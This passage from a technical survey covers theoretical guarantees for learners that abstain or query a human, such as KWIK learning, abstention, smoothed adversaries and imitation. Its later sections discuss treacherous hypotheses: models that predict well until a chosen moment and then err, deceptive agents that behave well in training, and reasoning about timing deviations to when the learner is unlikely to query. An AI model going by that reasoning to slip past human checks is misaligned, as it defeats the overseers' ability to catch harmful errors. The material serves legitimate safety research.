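Zhu and Nowak don't approximate the network by a linear model. They assume that each input is a point in a d-dimensional cube, and that the true probability of a positive answer has s bounded derivatives. They choose an architecture large enough to approximate every such function, then query only where the surviving networks disagree. With a noise condition like the one above, the learner gets within ε of the best achievable error rate after about

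θ × ε^(−(d + 2s)/(s(1 + β)))

queries, where θ is the disagreement coefficient. The table gives this number for an excess error of 1% and β = 1, with θ = 1. It omits constants, which can themselves depend on d and s.

| Coordinates (d) | Derivatives (s) | Queries | Answers needed without selective querying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 10¹² | 10¹³ |
| 10 | 2 | 10⁷ | 10⁸ |
| 10 | 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
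| 784 | 1 | 10^786 | 10^787 |
| 784 | 784 | 1,000 | 10,000 |

An earlier lower bound matches this formula apart from θ and logarithmic factors, so no algorithm can avoid exponential growth with d for functions of fixed smoothness. Choosing what to query saves at most a factor of ten in this example, and a large θ could cancel that. The networks are also impractically large, since approximating every allowed function to within 0.1 when s = 1 takes on the order of 10^d weights.

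A different assumption removes most of this dependence on d. Zhu and Nowak also consider the Radon BV² space, a class of functions that includes ReLU networks with one hidden layer and limits the overall size of their weights. For this class the exponent is (4d + 6)/((1 + β)(d + 3)), which never exceeds 4/(1 + β). For 784 coordinates and the same 1% excess error, the formula gives about 9,800 queries, again ignoring constants and taking θ = 1. A network with about 100 hidden units would be enough for the approximation.

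A small team could answer this many queries, but that would give only a low average error. The same formula requires about 10¹⁸ queries to reduce the excess error to one in a billion.

### Chow's excess error

The number of queries grows much more slowly as ε shrinks if the learner may abstain on hard inputs. Zhu and Nowak's *Efficient Active Learning with Abstention* scores such a learner by Chow's error,

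P(wrong prediction) + (1/2 − γ) × P(abstention),

where γ is a small number such as 0.01. An abstention then costs 0.49, slightly less than a random guess. Chow's excess error subtracts the error rate of the best classifier that has to predict every time.

For example, suppose that out of every 1,000 medical scans, 900 are unambiguous and the answer for the other 100 is a coin toss. The best classifier that always predicts is wrong on 50 scans, an error rate of 5%. A learner that abstains on the 100 ambiguous scans and is right about the rest has a Chow's error of 4.9%, so its excess error is −0.1%. A second learner also abstains on those 100 but misreads one of the 900 unambiguous scans. Its excess error is zero, however serious that mistake is.

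The slightly reduced penalty for abstaining saves many queries. A learner needs on the order of a million answers to tell whether a probability is 0.501 or 0.499, but only on the order of 10,000 to establish that it is close enough to 1/2 to abstain. This saving depends on comparing the learner with a classifier that can't abstain. If the learner had to match the best abstaining classifier, it would have to decide whether a probability was slightly above or below the cut-off for abstention, which is just as hard as telling 0.501 from 0.499.

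The algorithm keeps a range of plausible probabilities for each input. With γ = 0.01, it treats three typical cases as follows:

| Plausible range | Output | Query during training? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 to 0.80 | "positive" | no |
| 0.495 to 0.506 | abstains | no |
| 0.40 to 0.70 | its best guess | yes |

The learner therefore abstains when its estimate is precise enough to show that the two labels are almost equally likely, and queries when its estimate is too uncertain. If it instead queried whenever it couldn't determine which label was more likely, it might use its whole query budget on points where the labels are almost equally likely and either prediction is about as good.

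The third row is a problem for safety because the classifier can't query after training, yet it still guesses when the range is wide. Zhu and Nowak prove that it abstains only if the true probability is within γ of 1/2, a property they call proper abstention. It therefore makes a prediction on an unfamiliar input whose range is 0 to 1, where a KWIK learner would abstain. Chow's excess error allows this because it is an average over inputs.

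With abstention, the number of queries grows only like a power of log(1/ε), and this needs no assumption about noise. Zhu and Nowak call this an exponential improvement. But for networks that approximate smooth functions, there is another factor of

(1/γ)^(d + 2 + (d² + d)/2s).

The bound is 10^134 for ten coordinates with γ = 0.01 and s = 1, and it has more than 600,000 digits for 784 coordinates. In the Radon BV² space, the bound is still about 10^42 for ten coordinates.

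The lower bound for a single ReLU, described earlier, shows that some exponential growth is unavoidable, but it leaves a large gap. With γ = 0.01 and ten coordinates, the construction forces about 150,000 queries once ε is below about 4 × 10⁻⁹. With 784 coordinates, it forces about 10^430 queries, but only if ε is below about 10^−433. The number of queries is exponential because the learner must be right even on one abnormal input, which it could ignore at any realistic accuracy because that input would almost never occur.

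### Beyond the kernel regime

Practical networks usually learn features, meaning that training changes how they represent their inputs. This also changes the gradients g(x), so a bound based on the kernel at random initialization no longer applies to the trained network. As recently as December 2025, *Interactive Machine Learning* described rigorous guarantees on the number of labels needed for active learning with networks as "largely elusive".

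*Beyond Overparameterization* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves one of the first results for deep networks outside the kernel regime. The learner can query the true network at any input and receives its exact output. From these outputs, it recovers every weight of the true network, one layer at a time. Once its estimates are accurate enough, it doesn't need to query again, even on inputs unlike any it has seen.

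For L layers whose units raise their input to an even power k, the algorithm needs about d^(L² + O(L)) queries, where d is the number of input coordinates and O(L) is a term proportional to L. A learner that uses the neural tangent kernel (NTK) needs about d^(k^(L−1)) examples even for a moderate average error. With k = 4, d = 10 and five layers, the NTK learner needs about 10^256 examples. The algorithm needs about 10^25 queries, ignoring the O(L) term, which is far fewer but still impractical.

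The three approaches rest on very different assumptions:

| Result | True function | Inputs | Network | Do trained networks that learn features qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Awasthi and colleagues | Small S² under the kernel | Independent draws with few effective dimensions | Width of order T⁶ or more | No, because their kernel changes during training |
| Zhu and Nowak | Smooth, or of limited size in the Radon BV² space | Independent draws | Large enough to approximate every allowed function | Possibly, if training finds the best-fitting network |
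| Tang and colleagues | A polynomial network of known shape, with no negative weights after the first layer | The learner chooses them | The same shape as the true network | Only if they have this special form |

A person could not easily answer the queries in Tang and colleagues' method, because the algorithm chooses artificial inputs, which might look like static to a human, and requires precise numerical answers. The method also doesn't fit the protocol in which the environment chooses the inputs.

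Polynomial networks do have a finite query bound under that protocol. With three layers and k = 4, the network computes a polynomial of degree 16, which is a linear function of its terms. The rule from the route-planning problem therefore applies, and a learner with exact answers never needs more queries than there are possible terms, even if an adversary picks every input. A polynomial of limited degree can't be zero everywhere except in one small cap, as a ReLU can. The bound is 2,042,975 queries for ten coordinates, but about 10³³ for 784.

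## Which weaker demands give finite bounds, and at what price?

KWIK learning allows no mistakes, lets an adversary choose every input, and counts every abstention. Relaxing these demands can reduce a network's bound from a number with billions of digits to about 1% of the rounds in a very long run, but then the learner makes some mistakes or the theorem no longer limits the total number of queries. KWIK learning also requires the target function to be in the hypothesis class, and relaxing that requirement makes the bounds worse.

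### Smoothed adversaries

An adversary can force endless mistakes on threshold rules because it can place each load exactly in the middle of the range of limits that remain possible. A smoothed adversary can only choose a probability distribution from which the load is drawn at random. It is σ-smooth if it never makes any set of inputs more than 1/σ times as likely as a fixed base distribution does. If the base distribution spreads loads evenly between 0 and 5 tonnes and σ is 0.01, the adversary can concentrate its loads on an interval 0.05 tonnes wide, but no narrower. Once the range of possible limits is much narrower than that, most loads fall outside that range.

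Under this restriction, the VC dimension replaces the Littlestone dimension. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs on which the class can produce every combination of labels. Thresholds have a VC dimension of 1, because no threshold rule permits a heavy load and forbids a lighter one. Their Littlestone dimension is infinite, so *Online Learning* (2011) used them to argue for smoothed analysis. *Smoothed Analysis with Adaptive Adversaries* (2021) proved that the VC dimension governs regret almost as it does for independent data, even if the adversary reacts to earlier rounds.

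*Oracle-Efficient Online Learning for Beyond Worst-Case Adversaries* (2022) describes the property behind such results, a coupling between smoothed inputs and purely random ones. Roughly, a smoothed adversary is no more powerful than one that must pick each input from a batch of random draws. With σ = 0.01 and a billion rounds, a batch of a few thousand draws is enough.

For a class with VC dimension d, *Beyond Worst-Case Online Classification* (2025) gives a regret bound of √(T × d × log(T/σ)). If the class contains the truth, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) gives a much smaller bound on the number of mistakes, of order d log T + 1/σ. A threshold neuron with 784 inputs has a VC dimension of 785, so with σ = 0.01 the second bound is about 16,400 mistakes in a billion rounds, ignoring constants.

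A network with a billion 16-bit weights can represent at most 2^(16 billion) functions. Producing every labelling of m inputs takes 2^m functions, so the network's VC dimension is at most 16 billion. If its VC dimension is one billion, or one per weight, the bound is about 30 billion mistakes in ten trillion rounds, or 0.3% of rounds.

These figures assume that the learner sees the answer in every round. The 2025 paper also covers a learner that queries in randomly chosen rounds. With 10 million queries in a billion rounds, the bound for the single neuron rises to about 1.3 million mistakes. Ten million queries was within the reviewers' budget in the first section, so this query bound is usable if a 0.13% error rate is tolerable.

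A safety case also has to justify its choice of σ. Schwarzer and Niekum's hypothetical chat model misbehaves on about one in 100 million prompts. To cover users who send only those prompts, σ must be at most 10⁻⁸, which makes the 1/σ term in the mistake bound at least 100 million. Covering a user who finds one harmful prompt and sends it repeatedly requires a far smaller σ.

Smoothness also doesn't let a learner avoid all mistakes with few queries. Plaut and colleagues prove this for inputs spread evenly over a line and a mentor who answers "yes" only inside one hidden interval. This class has a VC dimension of just 2. Suppose the learner makes a million queries in a billion rounds, and the interval is one of 32 million equal sections. The learner can query in at most about 3% of the sections, so it probably never queries in the hidden one, where about 32 inputs will arrive. It therefore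 has about a 97% chance of making at least one mistake.

### Asking for help to avoid catastrophe

Since some mistakes are unavoidable, the algorithm in Plaut and colleagues' 2024 paper is designed to keep the harm from each one small. In each round, the agent's action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe, and the product of these chances is its chance of surviving the whole run. Regret is the mentor's chance of surviving the run minus the agent's. The agent never observes these chances, only the mentor's answers.

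The paper assumes local generalization, which means that if the agent takes the action the mentor would take at another input, its chance of avoiding catastrophe changes by at most L times the distance between the two inputs. For the crane, lifting a load slightly over the limit must be only slightly more dangerous than refusing it, so the assumption fails if the cable snaps at exactly 3 tonnes.

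The 2025 paper defends the assumption with the example of X-rays, where a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot usually carry similar risks. It argues that if the risk jumped at 3 mm, a good encoding would place the two spots far apart. The agent doesn't need to know the encoding, but it must be able to measure the distance from a new input to its nearest earlier queries.

In each round, the algorithm does the following:

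1. It draws a policy from a finite list that approximates the mentor's class, with probabilities that favour policies that have agreed with the mentor, and proposes that policy's action.
2. With a fixed probability p, it queries the mentor anyway and uses the answer to update those probabilities.
3. It also queries if the mentor has not chosen the proposed action at any nearby input, among those it queried earlier because they were unfamiliar.

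The first two steps limit the number of mistakes, and the third limits the harm from each. The hidden-interval example shows that limiting the number of mistakes isn't enough if one mistake can be fatal.

Local generalization alone isn't enough either. Suppose the mentor's correct action varies independently across the same 32 million sections, and L is 1. A wrong guess adds only about eight billionths to the risk on average. But with a million queries, the agent guesses wrong in almost half of the billion rounds, so its total chance of catastrophe is about 98%, even though the mentor is perfectly safe. Plaut and colleagues use this construction to prove that avoiding catastrophe is impossible in general. They exclude such mentors by requiring either a finite VC dimension with smoothed inputs or a finite Littlestone dimension.

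With VC dimension d, n coordinates per input and a largest distance D between inputs, the guarantees are of order

regret: (dL/σ) × T^(−1/(2n+1)) × log T

queries: T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) × ((d/σ) log T + Dⁿ).

For worst-case inputs, the same rates hold without σ if d is the Littlestone dimension. Regret and the fraction of rounds with a query both go to zero as T grows, but very slowly when n is large. The table is for a billion rounds with L, σ and D all equal to 1, and its last column omits constant factors.

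| Mentor's policy class | n | d | Rounds with a random query (step 2) | Bound on regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds on a line | 1 | 1 | 3% | 0.02 |
| One threshold neuron | 10 | 11 | 61% | 85 |
| One threshold neuron, small image | 784 | 785 | 99.3% | 16,000 |
| Network with a billion weights, small image | 784 | 1 billion | 99.3% | 2 × 10¹⁰ |

Regret is a difference between two probabilities, so any regret bound above 1 is vacuous. Only the first row avoids this, and its formula still allows about 690 million queries.

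The algorithm actually makes the random queries in the fourth column; they don't come from a loose proof. It sets p to T^(−1/(4n+2)), so on small images it queries in 99% of rounds. For p to fall to 10%, the run would need 10^3,138 rounds. The distance rule also stops working, because with 784 coordinates it treats an input as familiar if a suitable earlier query lies within 0.97, and no two inputs are more than 1 apart.

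An encoding would have to be very compact to help. Even with three coordinates, the algorithm makes random queries in 23% of rounds.

### Irreversible actions

The 2025 paper extends the result to environments where an action can permanently change what happens next. It illustrates the difficulty with a problem called "Heaven or Hell", in which one action leads to high reward forever, another to low reward forever, and the agent can't tell which is which. Many earlier guarantees compare the agent with a good policy that starts from the agent's current situation. By that standard, an agent in Hell does as well as possible, because no action there changes its reward. Plaut and colleagues instead compare the agent with a mentor who starts where the agent started and makes every decision.

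Their proof reuses the guarantee against catastrophe. Taking a path the mentor would have avoided can cost at most about T in reward, so the agent's expected shortfall is at most about T times the bound on catastrophe. The result is of order

L × T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) × (d log T + 1/σ),

and the number of queries grows with the same power of T. Earlier guarantees for irreversible environments with a mentor assumed a finite number of states, which an agent could eventually query one by one.

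The shortfall can never exceed T, so this bound is useful only if the bound on catastrophe is below 1. The last three rows of the table are therefore vacuous here too. Plaut and colleagues call their rates "only barely sublinear" for large n. They acknowledge that measuring distances perfectly amounts to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has. They suggest starting from a set of recorded demonstrations, so the agent needn't cover the whole space with queries.

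### Counting abstentions only on ordinary inputs

Another relaxation keeps the adversary but doesn't count abstentions on the inputs it inserts. In *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention*, Goel, Hanneke and colleagues (2023) study a stream of random "clean" inputs to which an adversary can add any number of its own. The labels are always correct, but the learner isn't told which inputs are clean. Mistakes still count on every input.

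Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, give the best current bounds. If the learner knows the clean distribution, then for any β > 0 it can guarantee

mistakes ≤ d ln(1 + β) / ln(4/3)

expected clean abstentions ≤ 2T/β.

For example, suppose a crane's clean loads are spread evenly between 0 and 5 tonnes, its limit could be anywhere in that range, and the program sets β to 1,000 for a run of 1,000 rounds. The program tracks 1 + βw, where w is the fraction of clean loads whose verdict is still open. For each new load, it calculates what this value would become after either answer. It abstains if both results exceed three-quarters of the current value, and otherwise predicts the answer with the larger result.

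If the adversary keeps inserting the middle load, the program is wrong ten times, and each mistake halves w. After the tenth mistake, w is below 1/1,000, and the program abstains on the next middle load. Clean loads will rarely land in such a narrow range, so the program loses almost nothing by abstaining there. But the adversary can keep inserting loads in the range, and the program will abstain on each one.

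For larger VC dimensions, the quantity has extra terms for groups of two or more clean inputs on which every combination of labels is still possible. It starts at no more than (1 + β)^d, shrinks by at least a quarter with each mistake, and never falls below 1, which gives the bound on mistakes.

For a threshold neuron with 784 inputs, a billion rounds and β = T, the new bound is about 57,000 mistakes and two clean abstentions. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025) states the 2023 bounds as d² log T mistakes and 6d abstentions, which give about 13 million and 4,710 for the same case. Over ten trillion rounds with a VC dimension of a billion, the new bound is about 100 billion mistakes, or 1% of rounds.

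If the learner doesn't know the clean distribution, Blanchard and colleagues bound the total number of mistakes and clean abstentions by order √(dT), as long as the adversary fixes its inputs in advance. That is about 890,000 for the neuron over a billion rounds. Yu and Blanchard's earlier bounds grew like T^(3/4). The new rate is the best possible up to a constant, because for every d there is a class on which no learner can do better. In the proof, the adversary inserts long blocks of inputs that are statistically indistinguishable from the clean block, so the learner has to be equally cautious on every block.

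The guarantees are much weaker if the adversary can react to the learner. For linear classifiers with p inputs, the bounds over T rounds then include a term of order p⁵ log⁵ T. With 784 inputs and a billion rounds, this term is about 10²¹.

A safety case that relies on these theorems has no limit on the total number of abstentions. If people have to answer them all, an attacker can overwhelm them with strange inputs. In a censored version, the learner needs no answer after it abstains, so a default policy could handle those inputs. The guarantees are almost as good if the adversary fixes its inputs in advance. However, the learner still makes mistakes. In Blanchard and colleagues' motivating example, a computer guesses which branch a program will take and starts work early, and a wrong guess only wastes time.

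### A class that may omit the truth

All the guarantees above require the learner's class to contain the true function or the mentor's policy. A small class gives a good bound but may omit that function or policy, and enlarging the class enough to avoid this often makes the bound useless.

Suppose the crane's limit could also depend on 20 yes-or-no conditions, such as strong wind, ice or a worn cable. Each combination of conditions still has one of the original four limits.

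| Conditions that may affect the limit | Abstentions, at most | The guarantee fails if |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | any condition matters |
| Any three of the 20 | 28,500 | a fourth condition matters |
| Any four of the 20 | 237,000 | a fifth condition matters |
| All 20 | 3.1 million | something outside the list matters |

The bound in the second row comes from counting. There are 1,140 ways to choose three conditions, and each choice has eight combinations with four possible limits per combination. Every abstention rules out at least one limit for at least one choice. After 24 eliminations for the same choice, only one limit per combination is left, and a 25th rules out the choice. The total number of abstentions is therefore at most 1,140 × 25 = 28,500.

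The dilemma also has exceptions, since the class in the second row has about 75 million rules and needs at most 28,500 abstentions. But the designer has to decide in advance that three conditions are enough, and the need for a fourth may not show up in the data for years.

The choice is harder for networks. A bigger network more likely can represent the true function, or something close to it, but even a single threshold neuron with 784 binary inputs needs up to 2⁷⁸⁴ abstentions.

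One compromise is to use a small class and allow a few exceptions. Zhang and Chaudhuri assume that the true labeling differs from some hypothesis in the class on at most l inputs. They prove that for some classes, including one with a single hypothesis, an adversary can force at least l mistakes from any learner that abstains only finitely often.

The earlier example of unsafe substances has this form, with "everything is safe" as the single hypothesis and up to five exceptions. For some infinite classes with Littlestone dimension d, the adversary can force l + d mistakes. Zhang and Chaudhuri show that randomizing predictions doesn't help.

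If the learner may make k mistakes, and k is at least l, a finite class does have a finite bound. Mistakes and abstentions together number at most

e(k + 1) × |H|^(1/(k + 1 − l)).

For a class of 2²⁰ hypotheses and five exceptions, the bound is about 17 million with five mistakes allowed, 19,500 with six, and 300 with ten. These figures are good for a system that can tolerate a few errors. They don't help if the exceptions are the dangerous inputs, because the learner is then allowed to get every one of them wrong. The number of exceptions also has to be small, but an omitted condition such as wind changes the verdict on many more than five lifts.

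### Imitation scored on average

Much of the theory of imitation makes no promise about individual rounds. A person demonstrates what to do on m independent inputs, and the theorem limits the learner's error rate on new inputs from the same distribution. Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, state a standard result of this kind. If a correct demonstrator's policy belongs to a finite class Π, maximum likelihood training has an error rate of at most

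6 ln(2|Π|/δ) / m

with probability at least 1 − δ. For a class of 2²⁰ policies and a δ of 1%, about 11,500 demonstrations are enough for a 1% error rate, whereas a learner that must never err may need a million answers. For a network with a billion 16-bit weights, the formula requires about 6.7 trillion demonstrations.

Joshi and colleagues weaken the assumption about the demonstrator. Many questions have a huge number of correct answers, and a class that describes exactly how every competent person would choose among them may be infinite. They assume only that one of |S| models correctly describes which answers are acceptable. Maximum likelihood can then fail even with two models, so they propose a different learner, which gives every model an equal weight at the start. For each question:

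1. The learner gives the answer that models with the most total weight accept.
2. The demonstrator gives a correct answer, and the learner discards every model that rejects it.
3. The learner doubles the weight of each remaining model that rejects the learner's own answer.

The total weight never rises, because the models under which the learner's answer is correct have at least as much weight as those under which the demonstrator's is correct. Each mistake doubles the weight of the true model, so the learner makes at most log₂|S| mistakes, whatever the order of the questions. If the m questions are drawn independently, averaging over the learner's successive predictors gives an expected error rate of at most log₂|S|/m.

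The learner gets no information about which of its answers were wrong, because a correct answer can differ from the demonstrator's. It also needs a demonstration in every round of training, and it has no rule for when to request one afterwards.

The bound on the average error rate guarantees less than one expected error over T later rounds only if m exceeds T × log₂|S|. With a million models and a billion rounds, that is about 20 billion demonstrations, or 20 times the effort the person would need to answer all billion questions directly.

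The rates also depend on the quality of the demonstrations. If the demonstrator is sometimes wrong, Joshi and colleagues' guarantee allows the learner an error rate about 1.4 times the demonstrator's, plus a term that shrinks as m grows. Noise can have a much larger effect on long tasks. In *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026), noise corrupts the expert's action with probability η at each of H steps, and the bound for learning from recorded trajectories grows by a factor of at least (1 − η)^(−H−2). With 10% noise and 100 steps, that is about 46,000 times as many trajectories.

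Goel, Pei and Wang (2026), in *Learning When to Stop*, restore a form of abstention for imitators that move to a new environment. For example, a car that learned on dry roads should pull over in a blizzard. Their learner has complete demonstrations from the old environment, but from the new one it has only recordings of the situations the expert encountered, without the expert's actions. It picks one policy that fits the demonstrations and a set of "validators" that also fit them. It stops as soon as any validator disagrees with the chosen policy.

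The number of validators depends on the accuracy required, but not on the size of the class or the length of the task. For deterministic policies, the method needs on the order of log|Π|/ε² trajectories from each environment. It then stops in at most a fraction ε of runs in the old environment. In the new environment, its expected extra cost before stopping is at most ε times the largest possible cost of a run. For 2²⁰ policies, the explicit constants give about 2.7 million trajectories and 1,080 validators for ε = 10%, and about 270 million trajectories for 1%.

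A learner that stopped whenever any surviving policy disagreed would have to check every policy in the version space. Goel and colleagues can use so few validators because the validators only have to catch most of the runs in which the chosen policy would depart from the expert. If the policy and the expert differ in one run in a million, the validators may all miss it, and the car will not stop.

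## Does it help if only a few rival hypotheses are dangerous?

Most wrong hypotheses are harmless. In the travel-agency example, a model that misjudges a client's taste for Michelin stars leads to a disappointing dinner. A learner that tolerates such errors and guards only against dangerous hypotheses can need far fewer queries. The number of queries depends on the ratio of the dangerous hypotheses' prior weight to that of the truth, and guesses at this ratio range from less than 1 to more than 2¹⁰⁰.

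A malign hypothesis, also called a treacherous model, predicts well until a chosen moment and then errs in a harmful way. Alignment researchers worry most about hypotheses that contain an agent with its own goals. For example, a program might predict a person's choices by simulating an intelligent planner. The planner could predict those choices accurately so that the learner keeps relying on the program, then make a false prediction when doing so would serve its own goals.

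### A vote with a safety margin

In the comments on michaelcohen's 2021 post, the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy sketched an algorithm in reply to Christiano's N-hypotheses example. It assumes a deterministic person who chooses between two actions, 0 and 1. The designer has to supply two numbers, which Kosoy calls δ and ε, although they are not the failure probability and tolerance of earlier sections:

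- δ is a lower limit on the prior weight of the truth. The learner starts by discarding every hypothesis with less weight than this.
- ε is an upper limit on the combined prior weight of all malign hypotheses.

In each round, the learner separately totals the prior weights of the surviving hypotheses that predict 0 and those that predict 1. It outputs the heavier side's prediction if that side leads by more than ε or the other side is empty. Otherwise it queries, and the answer eliminates one side. The table shows four possible rounds with ε = 0.1.

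| Weight predicting 0 | Weight predicting 1 | Lead | Learner's move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | outputs 0 |
| 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.04 | queries |
| 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.05 | queries |
| 0.06 | 0 | 0.06 | outputs 0 |

Cohen explained why malign hypotheses can't decide the vote. In the first row, at most 0.1 of the 0.50 weight on 0 can be malign, so harmless hypotheses put at least 0.40 on 0 and at most 0.30 on 1. The learner therefore gives the same output as it would without the malign hypotheses. In the last row, all the surviving hypotheses agree, including the true one.

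To count the queries, let M be the total weight of the surviving hypotheses. The learner queries only when the two sides are within ε of each other, so neither side weighs more than (M + ε)/2, and that is the most that can survive the answer. Each query therefore at least halves the amount by which M exceeds ε. Since M starts at no more than 1, it falls to 2ε or less after log₂(1/ε) queries. From then on, each query still removes at least one hypothesis, which has a weight of at least δ, so there can be at most 2ε/δ more. The total is of order

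log(1/ε) + ε/δ,

as Kosoy states.

Suppose the malign hypotheses have a combined weight of at most 2⁻¹⁰, about one in a thousand, and the truth has a weight of at least 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million. The first phase takes at most ten queries and leaves a total weight of at most 2⁻⁹, enough for 2,048 hypotheses of weight 2⁻²⁰, including the truth. The total is therefore at most 2,057 queries. Accounting for the halving that continues during the second phase lowers this limit to 1,043. A learner that queried whenever any two surviving hypotheses disagreed could need 1,048,575.

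No algorithm can avoid the ε/δ term without more information. If no harmless rivals remain, and the true hypothesis and ε/δ malign ones all have equal weight, Christiano's example applies to this smaller group, so the algorithm needs about ε/δ queries.

### What the argument takes for granted

Christiano agreed that the algorithm settles the number of queries for Bayesian predictors and deterministic people. The result about the number of queries is proven, but the claim that the outputs are safe depends on assumptions that Kosoy listed and partly questioned.

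One assumption is that a predictor built only from non-malign hypotheses is safe. Kosoy found this plausible but wanted a formal justification. Elsewhere in the discussion, she called a similar assumption cheating, because a sequence of actions can be dangerous even if each action comes from a different harmless hypothesis. For example, one hypothesis might steer a crane's load to the left of a pillar and another to the right. Either route is safe, but a program that switches between them halfway could hit the pillar. She suggested instead assuming that any dangerous strategy takes a long description, even given a description of the person.

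The guarantee is also weaker than that of KWIK learning, which allows no mistakes. If most of the weight is on honest hypotheses that ignore wind, the learner will approve a lift in a gale without asking. If nobody reports the mistake, it can make the same one again.

Kosoy also assumes that a query never makes safe behaviour unsafe, and says people should question this. Christiano worries that many such systems might stop to ask for help at the same time. For example, a person who has to answer thousands of drivers at once can't prevent a crash.

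The designer also needs values for both limits, which Kosoy acknowledges are hard to determine. Malign hypotheses can win a vote if ε is too low, and the learner discards the true hypothesis at the start if δ is too high.

People don't always make the same choice in the same situation, so a malign hypothesis could change the probabilities slightly instead of making one blatant error. Christiano guessed that the query count would then grow to the order of ε²/δ². Cohen was less sure that extending the argument to this case would be easy, because probabilities that shrink to zero can still have an infinite sum. For the same reason, his own theorem doesn't limit the total number of queries.

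### A gap of 100 bits

Christiano's main doubt was whether ε/δ is small. He thought there was a significant probability that the ratio is 2¹⁰⁰ or more, and believed that the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky thought so too.

The figure comes from priors that halve a program's weight for each extra bit of length, so a malign program 100 bits shorter than the honest one has 2¹⁰⁰ times its weight. The best-known of these priors is the Solomonoff prior, which *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) defines formally.

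If a model takes a trillion bits to describe, 100 bits is one part in ten billion. Christiano would find it surprising if the shortest honest and treacherous models were that close in length, unless a model's skills separate very cleanly from its values. This is his judgement of what is plausible, and he did not calculate either length.

The next table shows what different gaps would mean. It leaves out the logarithmic term, and its last column uses Christiano's guess.

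| Malign weight divided by the truth's | Queries, deterministic person | Queries, variable person |
|---|---|---|
| 2¹⁰ | 1,000 | 1 million |
| 2²⁰ | 1 million | 10¹² |
| 2²³ | 8 million | 7 × 10¹³ |
| 2¹⁰⁰ | 10³⁰ | 10⁶⁰ |

Ten million queries are enough for a gap of 23 bits if the person is deterministic, but only 11 bits if the person's behavior varies. The algorithm can work even when the truth is a trillion bits long, where a bound of 1/w would be useless, but only if the malign hypotheses are not much shorter than the truth.

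Cohen objected that a large weight on malign models doesn't by itself lead to many queries. Even if a single malign model has a billion times the weight of the truth, one query when it errs is enough to eliminate it. The number of queries becomes large only if there are many malign models and they err at different times.

Christiano replied that if one treacherous model is 100 bits shorter than the honest one, around 2¹⁰⁰ treacherous models must be simpler than the honest one, because one can add bits to the shorter model. Cohen accepted this, though he suspected that the additions might have a significant overhead.

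However, if the added bits are meaningless, all the variants err at the same moment, and one query removes them together. The variants cause separate queries if the bits specify when each one errs. Specifying one round out of a billion takes about 30 bits. With 100 bits to spare, every round in a billion-round run could have its own malign program that outweighs the truth by a factor of about 2⁷⁰, halved for each bit of extra instructions. Once the harmless rivals were gone, Kosoy's learner could have to query in every round.

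### Is the honest model shorter?

Cohen's best guess was that the honest model is shorter than a treacherous one, because a treacherous model must contain all the code for predicting correctly plus instructions for its deviation.

The problem would almost disappear if every malign program consisted of the true program followed by extra code for a deviation, and the computer could tell where each piece of code ends. The weights of all possible pieces of extra code add up to at most 1, a standard result for codes of this kind, so the malign programs together would weigh no more than the true program. If δ and the true program's weight were both 2⁻²⁰, Kosoy's learner would need at most 20 queries. Cohen and colleagues' imitator could need many more, because it doesn't take a vote and a single deviating model in its top set is enough to cause a query.

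But a treacherous program might have a shorter way to reach the truth. Christiano pointed out that part of a program can be longer than the program itself. A short program can generate a longer one and then run it, much as a compressed file unpacks into a larger document. A program could generate a simulation of a human in this way and be shorter than the simulation. Mark Xu makes a similar point in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) with an invented version of Python. The shortest programs in that version all run their code through a function that executes ordinary Python, so they lose any security features the invented version has.

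An honest program might be able to use the same trick. Christiano thought this question was the hard part of the problem. If the reasoning a treacherous agent uses to compress the human always had an equally short honest version, designers could pick the simplest model and wouldn't need a special algorithm. He suggested that a treacherous model might gain an advantage if, for example, the agent inside it noticed that the learner's simplicity prior was poor, replaced it with a better one, and identified the true model from less data.

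In the same discussion, Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, gave a toy model that also favours treacherous models. It compares two agents with identical planning machinery and different goals, so their lengths differ by roughly the difference in length between their goals. A deceptive agent behaves well in training whatever it ultimately wants, so a very simple goal is enough. An aligned agent has to contain a full description of the intended goal. If that took 120 bits and the deceptive agent's goal took 20, the deceptive agent's prior weight would be 2¹⁰⁰ times the aligned agent's. However, the toy model leaves out any extra code needed for deception. It also assumes that the honest hypothesis is a planner with a goal, whereas in imitation learning it is a model of a person.

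Kosoy at first had a different reason not to worry. She argued that if malign hypotheses were much simpler than the truth, we would probably already be living in a malign simulation, which would be a bigger problem than AI risk. She later withdrew this argument after Christiano raised an objection about what she calls bridge rules.

A hypothesis about the physical world must include the laws of physics and a bridge rule that identifies which part of that world produces the learner's data. Picking out one camera on one planet takes many bits. A simulated civilization that wanted to influence decisions in other worlds would concentrate on computers whose predictions matter, so a hypothesis that includes this civilization needs fewer additional bits for its bridge rule. That hypothesis can be shorter than the true one even if its physics is no simpler.

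To remove this advantage, Kosoy proposed a prior that penalizes the length of the physics but allows long bridge rules if they are easy to compute. Christiano worried that an attacker could exploit any flaw in such a prior. Kosoy replied that most flaws would affect ε and δ in similar ways, so their ratio would change little. Neither proved anything about the ratio under the new prior.

### When would malign hypotheses err?

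Many malign models cause few queries if they all err at the same moments. Cohen expected this to happen often, because some decisions matter more than others and a treacherous agent would prefer to err on the most important ones. The models as a group would benefit from spreading out their errors, because that would exhaust the person who answers queries. But each model can err only once, and a model that uses its error to tire the person out gains nothing for itself.

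Christiano replied that erring at a popular moment makes no sense if the learner is almost certain to query then. Suppose the learner can make at most a billion queries, and there are two billion competent treacherous models. Among the two billion best opportunities to err, there must be at least one where the learner queries with probability at most 1/2. A competent model would do at least as well as it could by erring there, so the expected harm is at least half of what an error at the two-billionth-best opportunity would cause. Christiano noted that this argument wasn't fully formal.

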